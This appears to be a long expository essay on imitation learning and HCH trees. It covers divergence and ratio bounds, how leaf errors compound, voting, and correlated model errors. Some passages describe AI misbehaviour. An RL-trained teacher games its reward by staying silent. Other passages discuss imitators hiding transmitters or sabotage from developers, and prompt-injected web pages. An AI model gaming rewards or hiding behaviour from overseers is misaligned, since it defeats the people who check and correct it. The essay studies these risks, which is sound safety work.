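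Later training can make an inhuman answer common even if the imitator first gives it only one time in a million. When developers train a language model on rewards, they often add a penalty for diverging too far from the base model, measured by KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues tested this safeguard on a conversation between a teacher and a student. The open model Mixtral wrote the student's lines, and a version of it trained on rewards wrote the teacher's. The reward was higher the more positive the student sounded. Over a whole transcript of 256 tokens, or word pieces, the trained teacher could diverge from Mixtral by at most 10 nats in one set of runs and 20 in another.

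The trained teachers tended to say nothing. Students often responded to silence with silence, and the scoring program rated an empty reply as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. A limit of 10 nats roughly allows behaviour that the base model would produce once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the human conversations behind the training data has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. The trained model had stayed close to Mixtral, the imitator, while moving further from the people Mixtral imitated.

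They also proved that a limit on total variation distance would work worse. Under such a limit, only the actions that maximise the reward become more likely, even if the base model is a perfect copy of a trusted person. With a limit of 0.001, an optimiser would shift that much probability to whichever actions score highest.

### A human judge

Developers can also test whether human judges can tell Hugh's answers from the imitator's. This is easier than estimating a distance between distributions, but it detects only differences that the judges notice. If a false summary of a drug trial reads like a true one and the judges can't check the data, the imitator could give the false summary every time and pass the test.

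Better judges don't entirely solve this. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes outputs whose faults nobody can find by inspection. An image can carry a secret message without any visible change, and a long program can contain a planted security hole. Comparing the probabilities that different models assign to an output may still reveal the fault, because a model that hides a message in an image gives that image a much higher probability than other models do.

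### A ratio bound

A ratio bound compares probabilities directly. It requires

i(y) ≤ (1 + ε) × h(y) for every answer y.

Summing this bound over the disastrous answers gives i(C) ≤ (1 + ε) × 10⁻⁹. If ε is 0.1, the imitator's chance of disaster is at most 1.1 in a billion. The bound holds for every set of answers, so nobody has to list the disastrous ones in advance. Any answer Hugh would never write also has probability zero for the imitator.

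*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) uses a bound of this type to stop models reproducing protected works. It compares a model with a "safe" one that never saw the work in question. If no output is more than 2ᵏ times as likely from the model as from the safe one, then no event is either, including copying the work. Bounding the KL divergence KL(i‖h) gives a similar result, but only if the logarithm of the probability ratio is rarely far from its average. Even then, a small extra probability δ remains, which could be much larger than one in a billion.

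In a comment on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post that announced Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator, Christiano asked for a bound that would keep the imitator's probability of catastrophe to at most 1 + ε times the demonstrator's. He thought HCH might need a very small ε.

The ratio bound only limits how far the imitator can raise an answer's probability above Hugh's. With ε at 0.1, the imitator can omit answers that together make up as much as 9% of Hugh's responses, as long as it spreads their probability over his other answers. It would then satisfy the bound but have infinite log loss, the standard training measure. An imitator with excellent log loss can also violate the ratio bound by any factor.

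The main difficulty is finding h(y). Hugh can supply sample answers, but nobody can say whether his chance of writing a particular paragraph is 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻¹². Vyas and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing one model with another, whose probabilities a computer can calculate. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) also compares two models, and limits how far a more capable model's output can diverge over a whole passage from that of a model trained only on permissively licensed text.

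Kalai and colleagues' algorithm uses several models and works even if nobody knows which ones are safe. Suppose a developer has three imitators of Hugh. Two give the disastrous answer with probability 10⁻⁹, and the third gives it with probability 0.9. The algorithm picks an imitator at random and draws an answer. To set the probability of accepting that answer, it averages the two lowest probabilities that the imitators assign to the answer and divides by the average of all three. The disastrous answer comes up on about 30% of draws, but the algorithm then accepts it with a probability of only about 3.3 × 10⁻⁹, so the chance of disaster per draw is 10⁻⁹. If the algorithm makes at most ten draws and returns no answer when it accepts none, the total risk is at most 10⁻⁸.

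This does bound a ratio, but it compares the output with the two safest imitators, not with Hugh. If all three imitators learned the same fault, the algorithm reproduces it. The algorithm also returns no answer if the safe models rarely assign similar probabilities to the same text, and Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little.

A ratio bound also can't make an answer safer than the reference. Vyas and colleagues note that if a prompt contains a protected text and asks for a copy, the safe model will probably supply one, so the other model may too. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can satisfy their definition and still enable users to copy works word for word.

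### Average error and worst-case error

The discussion so far has considered a single question, but a developer who reports one error figure for an imitator has usually averaged over many. That average is a poor guide to the imitator's error on any particular question.

If the average total variation distance is 0.001, the imitator might have a distance of 0.001 on every question, or it might match Hugh exactly on 999 questions in a thousand and never give an answer he might give on the remaining one. Asking again after a bad answer will usually produce a normal one if the errors are spread evenly, but another bad one if they are concentrated on one question. An attacker who finds that question can also ask it every time, raising the failure rate from one in a thousand to 100%.

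A rare disastrous answer is almost as hard to detect from average log loss. Suppose the imitator matches Hugh exactly on 999 questions out of a thousand. On the remaining question, it gives the disastrous answer with probability 99% and divides the other 1% among Hugh's answers in the right proportions. The KL divergence on that question is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, but the average over all thousand questions is only 0.0046 nats.

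The induction needs the imitator to match Hugh on every input a node can receive. For an approximate imitator, the corresponding guarantee limits how far it can differ from Hugh on any single question. Vyas and colleagues define their guarantee this way, with a limit that applies to each prompt separately. An average difference depends on which questions the developer averaged over, and the questions that arise inside a tree may not be the same ones.

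### Errors that make the imitator duller

In his 2018 critique, Yudkowsky accepted the argument for exact imitation but said it was not obvious to him how fast the guarantee weakens as the imitation gets worse. He thought this depended on the kind of inexactness, and compared three kinds.

If the imitator's output is only close to Hugh's by some numerical distance, he expected the guarantee to disappear quickly against clever adversarial changes. This distance is between two individual outputs, not between two distributions. For example, a summary that gives a dose as 100 mg instead of 10 mg differs from a correct one by a single character.

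He thinks an imitator that only fools a human judge comes with no guarantee, because it could add anything a person can't detect, such as the cube solver's hidden transmitter.

He was much more comfortable with an imitator that behaves exactly like Christiano "but 5 IQ points dumber". He said that if developers knew for certain that this was the only difference, they would have a pretty good guarantee against hidden transmitters. A slightly less intelligent Christiano would write worse programs but have no more reason to sabotage them.

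None of the four measures picks out this last kind of error. Suppose Hugh wrongly answers 15,075 to 3 × 5019 on 2% of tries, and a duller Hugh does so on 10%. The total variation distance between them is at least 0.08, and the duller Hugh is five times as likely to give that answer. On a hard question, the two might rarely agree. Most people would still rather have the duller Hugh in the tree than a model that matches Hugh except for one lethal answer in every thousand, even though the duller Hugh is a far worse imitation by total variation distance.

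Christiano's reply relies on this difference. He did not count on perfect imitation, so he wanted to train imperfect imitators that definitely do no "problematic optimization", meaning that they don't search for ways to achieve something nobody intended. He expected them to "mess up all over the place", and wanted a system in which being much less capable than a person does not make them malign. The system would have to make up for the lost ability by combining many of them.

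This is a more realistic aim than exactness, but the imitation itself no longer provides safety. Christiano needed another way to know that the errors were only errors, and he was relying on his smarter overseer and the search for bad cases. He told Yudkowsky that a proof that either was impossible would largely convince him that he was doomed. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to imitate even a person of below-average intelligence for a day would be clever enough to hide a great deal from its developers.

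### The robot that always fails

An imitator with limited abilities also faces a more basic problem, because the closest copy it can manage may be useless. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano imagines a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds in about three seconds on 95% of trials, and on the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. The robot takes ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock the pile over almost exactly as the person does.

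We can compare three robots: one that always fails, one that fails as often as the person and otherwise stacks slowly, and one that always stacks slowly.

| | Always fails | Fails 5% of the time | Never fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of doing what the person does on a given trial | 5% | 0.25% | 0 |
| Total variation distance from the person | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |
| KL(robot‖person) | 3.0 nats | infinite | infinite |
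| Largest ratio to the person's probability | 20 | infinite | infinite |

The robot that always fails ranks first or ties for first in every row, and the most useful robot ranks last or ties for last. A judge with a stopwatch would catch the slow robot every time, because the person never takes ten seconds. KL(person‖robot), the direction that log loss uses, is infinite for all three robots because none of them ever stacks the blocks in three seconds. If each robot did so on the same tiny fraction of trials, this measure would also be lowest for the robot that failed on all the others.

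Christiano argues that the developer wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly and successfully, which the person never does. Imitation was attractive because it promised an AI that "never does anything you wouldn't do". He concluded that an imperfect imitator doesn't guarantee this, and that developers wouldn't even want it to. The imitator's behavior depends on how it approximates a target it can't reach.

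The same thing could happen at a leaf. Suppose Hugh solves a difficult statistical problem on 95% of tries and otherwise reports that he made no progress. A model that can't do the statistics can still copy that report, which makes it useless but harmless. If Hugh instead gave confident wrong answers when he failed, the closest imitation the model could manage might be to give confident wrong answers every time.

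### Meeting halfway

One response is to train the model for good results or high ratings instead of imitation, which brings back the risks of optimising for a reward. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano instead suggests that the human act in a way the AI can copy. In the block example, Hugh would take ten seconds.

In each round of the proposal, Hugh, a human, and Arthur, the AI being trained, both attempt a task, and another AI, Eva, guesses who produced which attempt. Arthur tries to pass for Hugh. Hugh also tries to pass for Arthur, but he must always complete the task. For example, if the task is stacking blocks and Eva notices that only Hugh stacks quickly, he slows down. If she then notices that only Arthur drops the blocks, Arthur has to stop dropping them. He can do this because Hugh is now demonstrating a method within Arthur's abilities.

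Arthur is rewarded only for resembling Hugh, not for building a good pile. Christiano argues that only Hugh's decisions are therefore optimised for real-world results, which makes a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely. Eva may add some protection, because Hugh is very unlikely to do anything catastrophic. If she can recognise a catastrophic action, she can treat it as a sign that Arthur produced it.

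This depends heavily on Eva being able to tell success from failure, and on Hugh understanding her judgements well enough to adapt to them. Yudkowsky objected that schemes of this type need a judge that is at least as smart as the system it judges and that developers can trust. Even a perfect Eva would only push the total variation distance towards zero, and a small distance still allows rare disasters.

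This approach limits what Hugh and Arthur can do. Christiano describes the result as their "intersection", meaning they can learn a task only if each can do it in a way that Eva can't tell from the other's. The intersection can be weaker than either of them. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, both can cross a room, but their intersection can't move at all. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano gives the example of a video game in which the human sometimes collects a star and the AI can't learn to. Eva learns that whoever collects a star is human, so the human stops collecting stars and tries to score well without them.

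Christiano hopes to recover some of the lost ability by giving Hugh AI assistants that help him find methods Arthur can copy, and by repeating the process with more capable systems. He was less sure that this repetition would work for imitation than for training on human approval.

With meeting halfway, the imitator would copy a Hugh who avoids every method it can't reproduce. The all-human tree used as the standard for HCH must therefore be made of Hughs under the same restriction. Their intentions are the same as the original Hugh's, but their tree may no longer be able to answer the question.

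## How errors at single questions affect the whole tree

A small error rate at each leaf matters more when the tree has many leaves. Suppose Hugh splits a question into five parts, and each copy who receives a part splits it into five more. After three levels of splitting, the tree has 125 leaves and 31 nodes above them. For now, people work at the 31 upper nodes and an imitator answers at the leaves.

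If the imitator answers 0.1% of questions wrongly, independently at each leaf, then all 125 leaf answers are right with probability 0.999¹²⁵, or about 88%. At least one is wrong in about 12% of runs, even though the imitator would look excellent in a test of single questions.

### Adding and multiplying over 125 leaves

A wrong answer at a leaf does not always make the final answer wrong, so the developer needs to know how much such errors can change the tree's output. That depends on which measure of imitation error the developer has kept small.

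Suppose that on every question the total variation distance between the imitator's answers and Hugh's is at most 0.001. We can then pair the answers in the two trees so that each pair differs with probability at most 0.001. The trees can reach different conclusions only if some pair differs, and with 125 leaves the probability of that is at most 125 × 0.001 = 0.125. Replacing Hugh with the imitator at the leaves therefore adds at most 0.125 to the probability of any event.

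That bound is tolerable for common events. If the all-human tree gives good advice 90% of the time, the new tree does so at least 77.5% of the time. But if the all-human tree recommends something disastrous once in a billion runs, the bound allows the new tree to do so in one run in eight. The actual rate could be close to that. If 0.1% of the imitator's answers at each leaf are disastrous, and one such answer is enough to mislead everyone above it in the tree, the disaster occurs in about 12% of runs.

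Ratio bounds multiply across answers instead of adding. In the induction for exact imitators, the probability of a whole exchange was a product with one factor for each thing a node writes. Replacing the leaves changes 125 of these factors. If the imitator is never more than 1.001 times as likely as Hugh to give any answer, the product grows by a factor of at most 1.001¹²⁵, or about 1.13. The same bound applies to the probability of any event, so the one-in-a-billion disaster becomes at most 1.13 in a billion.

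KL divergence also adds up over the leaves. If it is at most two millionths of a nat on each question, the total is at most 250 millionths, so the probability of the disaster could be as high as about one in 4,000.

| Limit at each leaf | Highest chance of a disaster that the all-human tree causes once in a billion runs |
|---|---|
| Total variation distance of 0.001 | 1 in 8 |
| KL(h‖i) of two millionths of a nat | 1 in 4,000 |
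| Probability ratio of 1.001 | 1.13 in a billion |

An imitator that meets the ratio bound in the last row also meets the distance bound in the first, but the reverse isn't true. For total variation distance to give a comparable guarantee, adding no more than one in a billion, the distance at each leaf would have to be at most eight trillionths.

None of these limits is strict enough for cousin_it's ten-level tree, which has a billion leaves. Even the ratio bound, compounded over that many leaves, becomes too large to rule anything out. The disaster would stay less than twice as likely as before only if the ratio at each leaf exceeded 1 by no more than about 0.7 billionths. This supports Christiano's guess that HCH might need a very small ε.

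### Calls that contradict each other

All these bounds assume that the calls are independent given their inputs. The AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor pointed out that this independence itself creates a problem when the imitator is unsure what the person is like.

In her example, a person answers 0 to question "a" and 1 to question "b", or the other way round. The imitator has no evidence about which, but it can work out that the two answers sum to 1. Asked either question alone, it can do no better than answer 0 or 1 with equal probability. These answers are calibrated, meaning that across many such cases the person gives each answer as often as the imitator's probabilities imply. But if a program calls the imitator once for each question and adds the results, the sum is 1 with probability 0.5, and 0 or 2, which the real person could never have produced, with probability 0.25 each.

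The real person's answers are fixed, and the spread in the imitator's answers comes only from missing information. Premise 3 of the substitution argument therefore fails, but the failure is hard to detect. Taylor noted that asking one question cannot distinguish a predictor that has the right connections between answers from one that has none. Asking several questions at a time could, but this takes more resources, and in a large tree the connections that matter may involve a great many answers at once. She gave up on predicting large computations built from calls to a person.

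She still thought it useful to run such a computation with the imitator in the person's place. She saw it as a collaboration among slightly different clones, because each call in effect draws a new version of the person from those consistent with the imitator's information. If the imitator has no information about Bob's favourite colour, a program that queries it twice for that colour will sometimes get two different answers.

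The same thing could happen at the 125 leaves. Suppose the question at each leaf is whether one trial found an acceptable rate of side effects, and nothing in the training data shows whether Hugh would accept a rate of 5%. Real Hughs would all apply the same standard, but the clones would apply a mixture of standards, so the copy of Hugh who compares their verdicts might mistake a difference between standards for a difference between drugs. Hugh could prevent this by writing the standard into each subquestion, if he thought of it.

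Taylor expected that people could work with slightly different versions of themselves, and the versions differ only slightly when the imitator knows a lot about the person. Christiano told her he was optimistic about a tree of clones and pessimistic about predicting the real HCH with all its connections. This is his distinction between HCH^P and P's prediction of HCH. Taylor had doubts about her own starting assumption that an imitator can come close to the best available prediction on every question.

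On her reading, the organisers also have to trust people other than Hugh. They chose him because they knew him, but the tree now contains everyone whose answers would fit the training data as well as his.

### Voting

An old way to get reliable results from unreliable parts is to do the work several times and take the majority answer. If each of three copies is wrong 1% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong with probability 3 × 0.01² − 2 × 0.01³, or about 0.03%. In the 125-leaf tree, three votes at each leaf would cut each leaf's error rate from 0.1% to three in a million. The share of runs with a wrong leaf would fall from 12% to 0.04%, but each run would take 375 leaf calls instead of 125. If one wrong leaf is enough to cause a disaster, the probability of disaster could still be 375,000 times higher than one in a billion.

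Christiano calls this reliability amplification. He thinks any version of his scheme that relies on imitation needs it, because otherwise each round of combining copies makes the result less reliable. In *Universality and security amplification*, he imagines a failure worse than an arithmetic slip, in which one day in a million he is struck by "an irresistible urge to watch the world burn". A group of copies could outvote the affected copy, perhaps reducing the rate to one day in a billion.

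Counting votes is easy when there is one right answer. For open questions, Christiano suggested that three copies discuss the question and each propose an answer. Each copy then approves any number of the three proposals, and the procedure picks at random among those with the most approvals. This works only if good copies can recognise good answers better than chance. Suppose there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks one of the hundred at random. If the copies with good answers cannot agree, no vote will reduce the 1% error rate. The scheme also fails if the one bad copy is much cleverer than the other two. The discussion also leaves each copy less time for the question itself.

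The most striking success of voting so far is in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), where GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The solver must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one, which takes at least 1,048,575 moves. Each call gave the model the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model returned one move and the resulting position.

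At an error rate of about one in a thousand, a run without voting would almost certainly fail within the first several thousand moves. Meyerson and colleagues therefore sampled answers for each move until one answer led every other by three votes. If each call is right 99.9% of the time, this rule makes about one wrong decision in a billion, and the required lead grows only logarithmically with the number of moves. They also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since these were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. The program made every move correctly.

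The errors were nearly independent. In two runs on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, the model never got the same move wrong in both runs. Over the full puzzle, though, the first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than independence predicts, and discarding suspicious answers removed some of these cases. Move 10,241 needed 18 votes. In both published examples of wrong answers to it, the model read one stack from the wrong end and mistook the largest disk on that peg for the top one.

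This puzzle is a long chain of moves with a known strategy and exactly one right move at each step. A smaller experiment in the same paper looks more like HCH. The model itself split a multiplication into two simpler problems, split those again to a fixed depth, and combined the results. Copies of the model voted on the splits, the small answers and the combinations. With enough votes, this method solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers.

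### Errors that the copies share

Voting cannot remove an error that every copy makes. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) proves this for a simple model of correlated voters. If three voters are each right with probability p and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. As the correlation rises, this probability falls steadily to p, the accuracy of one voter.

Voting protects the 125 leaves much less if the copies share even a small fraction of their errors. Suppose the imitator's error rate is still 0.1%, but a tenth of its errors are on questions that every copy gets wrong. With three votes at each leaf, about 1.3% of runs then have at least one wrong leaf, over thirty times the figure for independent errors. Voting also increases the chance of error on any question that a copy is more likely to get wrong than right. If each copy has a 60% chance of giving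 the same wrong answer, the majority of three gives it 65% of the time.

There is plenty of evidence that language models share errors, even when different companies built them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on about 12,000 multiple-choice questions and 71 models on another 14,000. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the group of 349, against 13% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random, and 60% of the time in the group of 71, against 33%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture chose the same wrong answer more often. More accurate models also did so more often, even after accounting for shared company and architecture. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) likewise found that the most accurate models it tested as judges made the same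 error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how shared errors affect a vote. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from the other in 1,000 pairs. Their errors overlapped so much that the nine votes held about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent voters of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. New wording and more random sampling made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. By the same measure, ten human votes held as much information as 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones.

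These are mixtures of different models, but a tree normally uses copies of one model. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a report on competition mathematics, states that the same model with the same prompt makes the same systematic mistakes whatever the random seed. The report also found that giving each copy a different strategy, such as working backwards or trying small cases, did not solve this problem.

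*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that how often all models fail at once cannot, in general, be calculated from how often pairs fail together, because groups with identical pairwise correlations can differ in how often all their members fail. That rate limits a vote's accuracy, since a vote cannot pick an answer that no model gave. All 67 models were wrong on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, more than twice the rate implied by the pairwise figures, though this result rests on only 17 problems. A vote can also be much less accurate than this limit allows. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

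The Hanoi result is compatible with this. GPT-4.1 mini had clear instructions for every move and occasionally slipped, and such slips rarely repeat across copies. The models in the other studies mostly failed because they did not know something or had learned something false, and a copy has the same problem. Voting should therefore work very well for a leaf that multiplies 3 by 5019, but three copies may offer little more than one for a leaf that judges whether a drug trial was properly designed.

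Copies of Hugh would share mistakes too, and voting among them would not help if a misleading argument persuaded every copy who read it. The all-human tree already contains those shared faults, and we assume it is trustworthy anyway. An imitator is likely to add shared faults that Hugh does not have.

Errors at different leaves can also have the same cause. Suppose one misunderstanding makes all 125 leaves wrong in 0.1% of runs, and all of them are right in the other runs. The average number of wrong answers is the same as with independent errors at the same rate per leaf, and far fewer runs contain a wrong answer. But in the runs that do, all the leaves agree, so nobody higher in the tree sees a contradiction.

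### When a wrong answer is caught, diluted or passed up

The effect of a wrong leaf on the final answer depends on the node that reads it. The copy of Hugh who needs 300 × 5019, for example, hears from a leaf that 3 × 5019 is 15,075. He can reject this without redoing the multiplication, because 3 × 9 is 27 and so the answer has to end in 7. If he doesn't check, he adds two zeros and sends up 1,507,500, which turns the leaf's error of 18 into an error of 1,800 in the final answer.

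People catch errors like this when checking an answer takes much less effort than producing it, when two answers contradict each other, or when an answer is strange. They are unlikely to notice that a fluent summary of a trial gets one result wrong, because it looks just like a correct summary and they have not seen the data.

Some ways of combining answers reduce the effect of an unnoticed error. If every node averages five estimates, a leaf estimate that is 125 too high raises the final estimate by only 1 after three levels of averaging. Taking the median at each node would usually remove the error. For other questions, a single error can decide the final answer. If Hugh asks whether any of 125 trials recorded a death, and only one did, a false "no" from that trial's leaf makes the final answer wrong.

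Experiments with groups of language-model agents show similar differences. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared 260 set-ups. In some, a program joined the agents' outputs without checking them, while in others a coordinating agent checked them first. The estimated factor for the extra work that errors caused was 17.2 without a checker and 4.4 with one. The groups failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent, so the effect on results was much smaller.

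A group's structure also affects how well it withstands errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 29,000 runs in which researchers corrupted messages between agents. Groups with a flat structure still completed 53% of their tasks, because the evidence could reach its destination by another path, while hierarchical groups and simple chains completed about 3%. About a fifth of the failures were not immediately apparent. HCH is a hierarchy in which every leaf has exactly one path to the top, though Hugh can add paths by asking two different subquestions that bear on the same fact.

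A leaf can help by reporting its uncertainty. The node above can then ask another node or pass the uncertainty up, so that the top node receives an uncertain answer instead of a wrong one. This requires an imitator that is not overconfident about how well it predicts Hugh's answers.

### Replacing only the leaves, or every node

With people at the 31 upper nodes, a person reads every answer that the imitator writes. A leaf's error has to get past three of them, one at each level, to reach the final answer. Let r be the share of wrong answers that a node passes up. On average, the leaves then contribute 0.125 × r³ errors per run to the final answer. If the imitator works at every node, the 31 upper nodes can introduce errors of their own, and these have fewer nodes to get past. At the same error rate of 0.1%, the total is

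0.001 × (125r³ + 25r² + 5r + 1).

| Wrong answers that each node passes up | Errors reaching the top per 100 runs, leaves replaced | Errors reaching the top per 100 runs, every node replaced |
|---|---|---|
| All | 12.5 | 15.6 |
| Half | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| A fifth | 0.1 | 0.4 |

In this tree, each further level of splitting multiplies the number of leaves by five and adds one more node above each leaf that might catch its mistakes. Deeper trees therefore deliver more errors to the top if nodes pass up more than a fifth of the wrong answers they receive. If nodes pass up less than a fifth, each new level contributes fewer errors than the level above it.

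Developers could estimate r by planting errors. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, ran groups of agents with and without a planted error and measured how strongly each agent's output responded to a changed input. They combined these responses along the paths through the group to predict how far the final answer would move. Their predicted ranking of the set-ups by vulnerability had a correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking.

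The table understates how many errors full replacement lets through, because r is unlikely to stay the same when a model takes over the checking. Kim, Garg and colleagues had models grade one another by comparing answers. Each grader tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. In a tree that uses one imitator throughout, copies of that imitator check each other's work. If people would pass half of the wrong answers up the tree but the imitator passes nine in ten, the number of errors reaching the top rises from 1.6 per 100 runs when only the leaves are replaced to about 12 when every node is.

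Voting also reduces errors less when an unreliable model counts the votes. John von Neumann studied this problem for computers built from faulty parts, and Schulman, of Caltech, gives the formula. If three answers are each wrong 1% of the time and the counter errs 0.1% of the time, the result is wrong about 0.13% of the time, compared with 0.03% with a perfect counter. Once the counter errs one time in six, a vote of three no longer improves on a single answer. Ordinary software can count identical answers without error, as it did for the Hanoi puzzle. But in a fully replaced tree, the imitator has to judge whether two paragraphs of medical advice agree.

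One bad message can also spread through a group made up only of models. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted a single false item in groups built with six common frameworks and caused widespread failure. Adding software that traces the source of each claim kept the error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs.

All of this favours keeping people above the leaves, but this takes a lot of human time. At 15 minutes a node, the 31 people in the small tree need almost eight hours in total. In cousin_it's tree, even if the imitator handled the billion leaves, about 111 million nodes would each still need a person for a day. A tree that large is practical only if the imitator also does most of the splitting and combining.

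If the imitator also chooses how to split a question, it can make a type of error that no check on the answers can find. Suppose an imitator at an upper node asks five questions about a drug but leaves out the one Hugh would have asked, about its interactions with other medicines. All five answers can be correct and unanimous, and the recommendation can still be dangerous. The imitator may also word a subquestion in a way Hugh never would, and nobody has measured how often the node below gets such questions wrong.

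## Unusual subquestions and how well models reproduce human answers

An imitator learns from questions that people have already answered, but an HCH tree generates new ones as it runs. This does no harm when the new question is 3 × 5019, because the training text contains many similar calculations. But when someone splits a question about a drug, a leaf may receive "Does the second exclusion apply to the later group?" with four lines of a table. The imitator still has to write what Hugh would write, even though probably nobody has ever answered that question on record.

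The substitution argument works only if the model matches the human on every input a node can receive, including odd ones. Researchers have compared models with people mainly on surveys and psychology experiments, where the questions are clear and complete, and even there the models match people only loosely.

### Where unusual subquestions come from

Splitting a question usually removes context. The copy who worked out 3 × 5019 did so without knowing what the product was for, but a copy asked whether a 5% rate of side effects is acceptable needs to know whether the drug treats headaches or cancer. Whoever splits the question chooses what context to pass on, and people who have spent an hour on a problem easily forget what a newcomer doesn't know.

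The software also makes some subquestions unusual. In Ought's budgeted version, each question comes with a limit on how many calls the node may make. Zhang and colleagues' program shows the root shortened printouts of Python variables, and a program that cuts a long text into chunks may start a chunk in the middle of a sentence. People rarely answer questions in these forms, so a model has little human writing from which to learn how they would.

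Nodes above the leaves also read answers. When an imperfect imitator at a leaf writes something Hugh never would, the node above receives an input that no Hugh has ever had to deal with. Other inputs are deliberately strange. A leaf that summarises web pages reads whatever their authors wrote, which may include false claims or instructions aimed at language models.

Training can easily miss all of this. If developers record the real Hugh's answers only at the top of the tree, the records will cover how he handles whole questions but almost nothing about the fragments further down. Developers have to deliberately give him questions from the middle and bottom of the tree too.

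Wei Dai, a long-standing critic of Christiano's programme, shared Yudkowsky's doubt that accurate imitations would arrive before dangerous AI, partly because an imitator has to reproduce a person's quirks as well as their values and reasoning. Michael Cohen replied that an imitator only has to model people in the situations they will face. That is a good answer for an imitator doing ordinary office work, but in a tree the situations are the subquestions, and nobody knows what they will be until the tree runs.

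### Questions that would defeat Hugh as well

The imitator will sometimes mishandle a strange input that Hugh would handle well. Hugh might respond to the fragment about the second exclusion by saying he can't tell which group it means. A model trained mostly on answerable questions may instead pick a group and answer confidently. This is an ordinary failure of imitation, and training on more of Hugh's answers to such fragments should reduce it.

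At other times Hugh himself would fail, and a perfect copy of him would fail too. He might fall for a misleading argument, or give a careless answer to a moral question so far from ordinary life that his intuitions are no guide. Wei Dai calls such failures "human safety problems". He argues that researchers shouldn't assume from the start that people are safe, since people may be safe only in the narrow range of conditions they are used to. More data from Hugh can't fix these failures, because his own answers contain them.

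The premise that the all-human tree is trustworthy covers any strange questions that Hughs would ask each other, but not inputs that arise only because models are in the tree, such as a garbled answer from a leaf or a message that an attacker has tuned on a copy of the imitator. The tree can fail on these inputs even if every node responds exactly as Hugh would. Measurements of fidelity would not reveal the danger, because they count a model that copies Hugh's mistake as accurate.

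### Predicting people in experiments

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduces Centaur, the broadest attempt to imitate people across many tasks. Centaur is Meta's open language model Llama 3.1 70B, trained further on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. The training penalised only errors in predicting what people chose.

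Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on a held-out tenth of the participants and on experiments that were not in its training data. They measured log loss, which converts to the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gave to the choices people made.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' model for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
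| A choice between two options, extended to three | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, a new subject | 19% | 15% | none |

The rows are not comparable because the tasks differ in difficulty and answer format. Within each row, training on human choices helped, even where the story, the structure or the whole subject was new. Binz and colleagues found the same in six further experiments unlike those in the training data. This is encouraging evidence for the substitution argument that imitation can extend beyond the training questions.

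But in these tests Centaur saw everything the person had done so far and predicted only the next choice. A node in a tree has to write a whole answer, and each word it writes becomes part of the input for the next. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, show why this matters with an example. Suppose someone chooses repeatedly between two slot machines, one of which pays out more often, and the odds swap halfway through. A model that always repeats the person's last choice will predict nearly every choice correctly, but if it plays by itself, it will never switch machines.

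When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play such a game on its own, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs not at all. Yet it had predicted choices better than the ordinary chat version of Llama, which played in a more lifelike way. They compared the models with a simulated learner in this game, not with recorded people. In a second game, real participants explore more when they have more turns left, but Centaur did not. Binz and colleagues had run Centaur on its own in the same game and reported scores and exploration much like people's, so the two groups disagree about how human its play is.

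The third task was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Centaur's training data. Participants have to work out an unstated rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes, which people generally do well. Centaur kept using old rules and lost track of correct ones considerably more often than people did. A model designed for the task was better than Centaur at both predicting and producing choices.

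Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition*, came closer to testing unusual subquestions by altering the input. On the four tasks where Centaur matched people best, they removed the instructions, removed everything except the list of keys pressed, or replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time. Centaur still predicted the original choices better than the psychologists' models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two when only the list of keys remained. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as how often people repeat a choice, instead of understanding the task.

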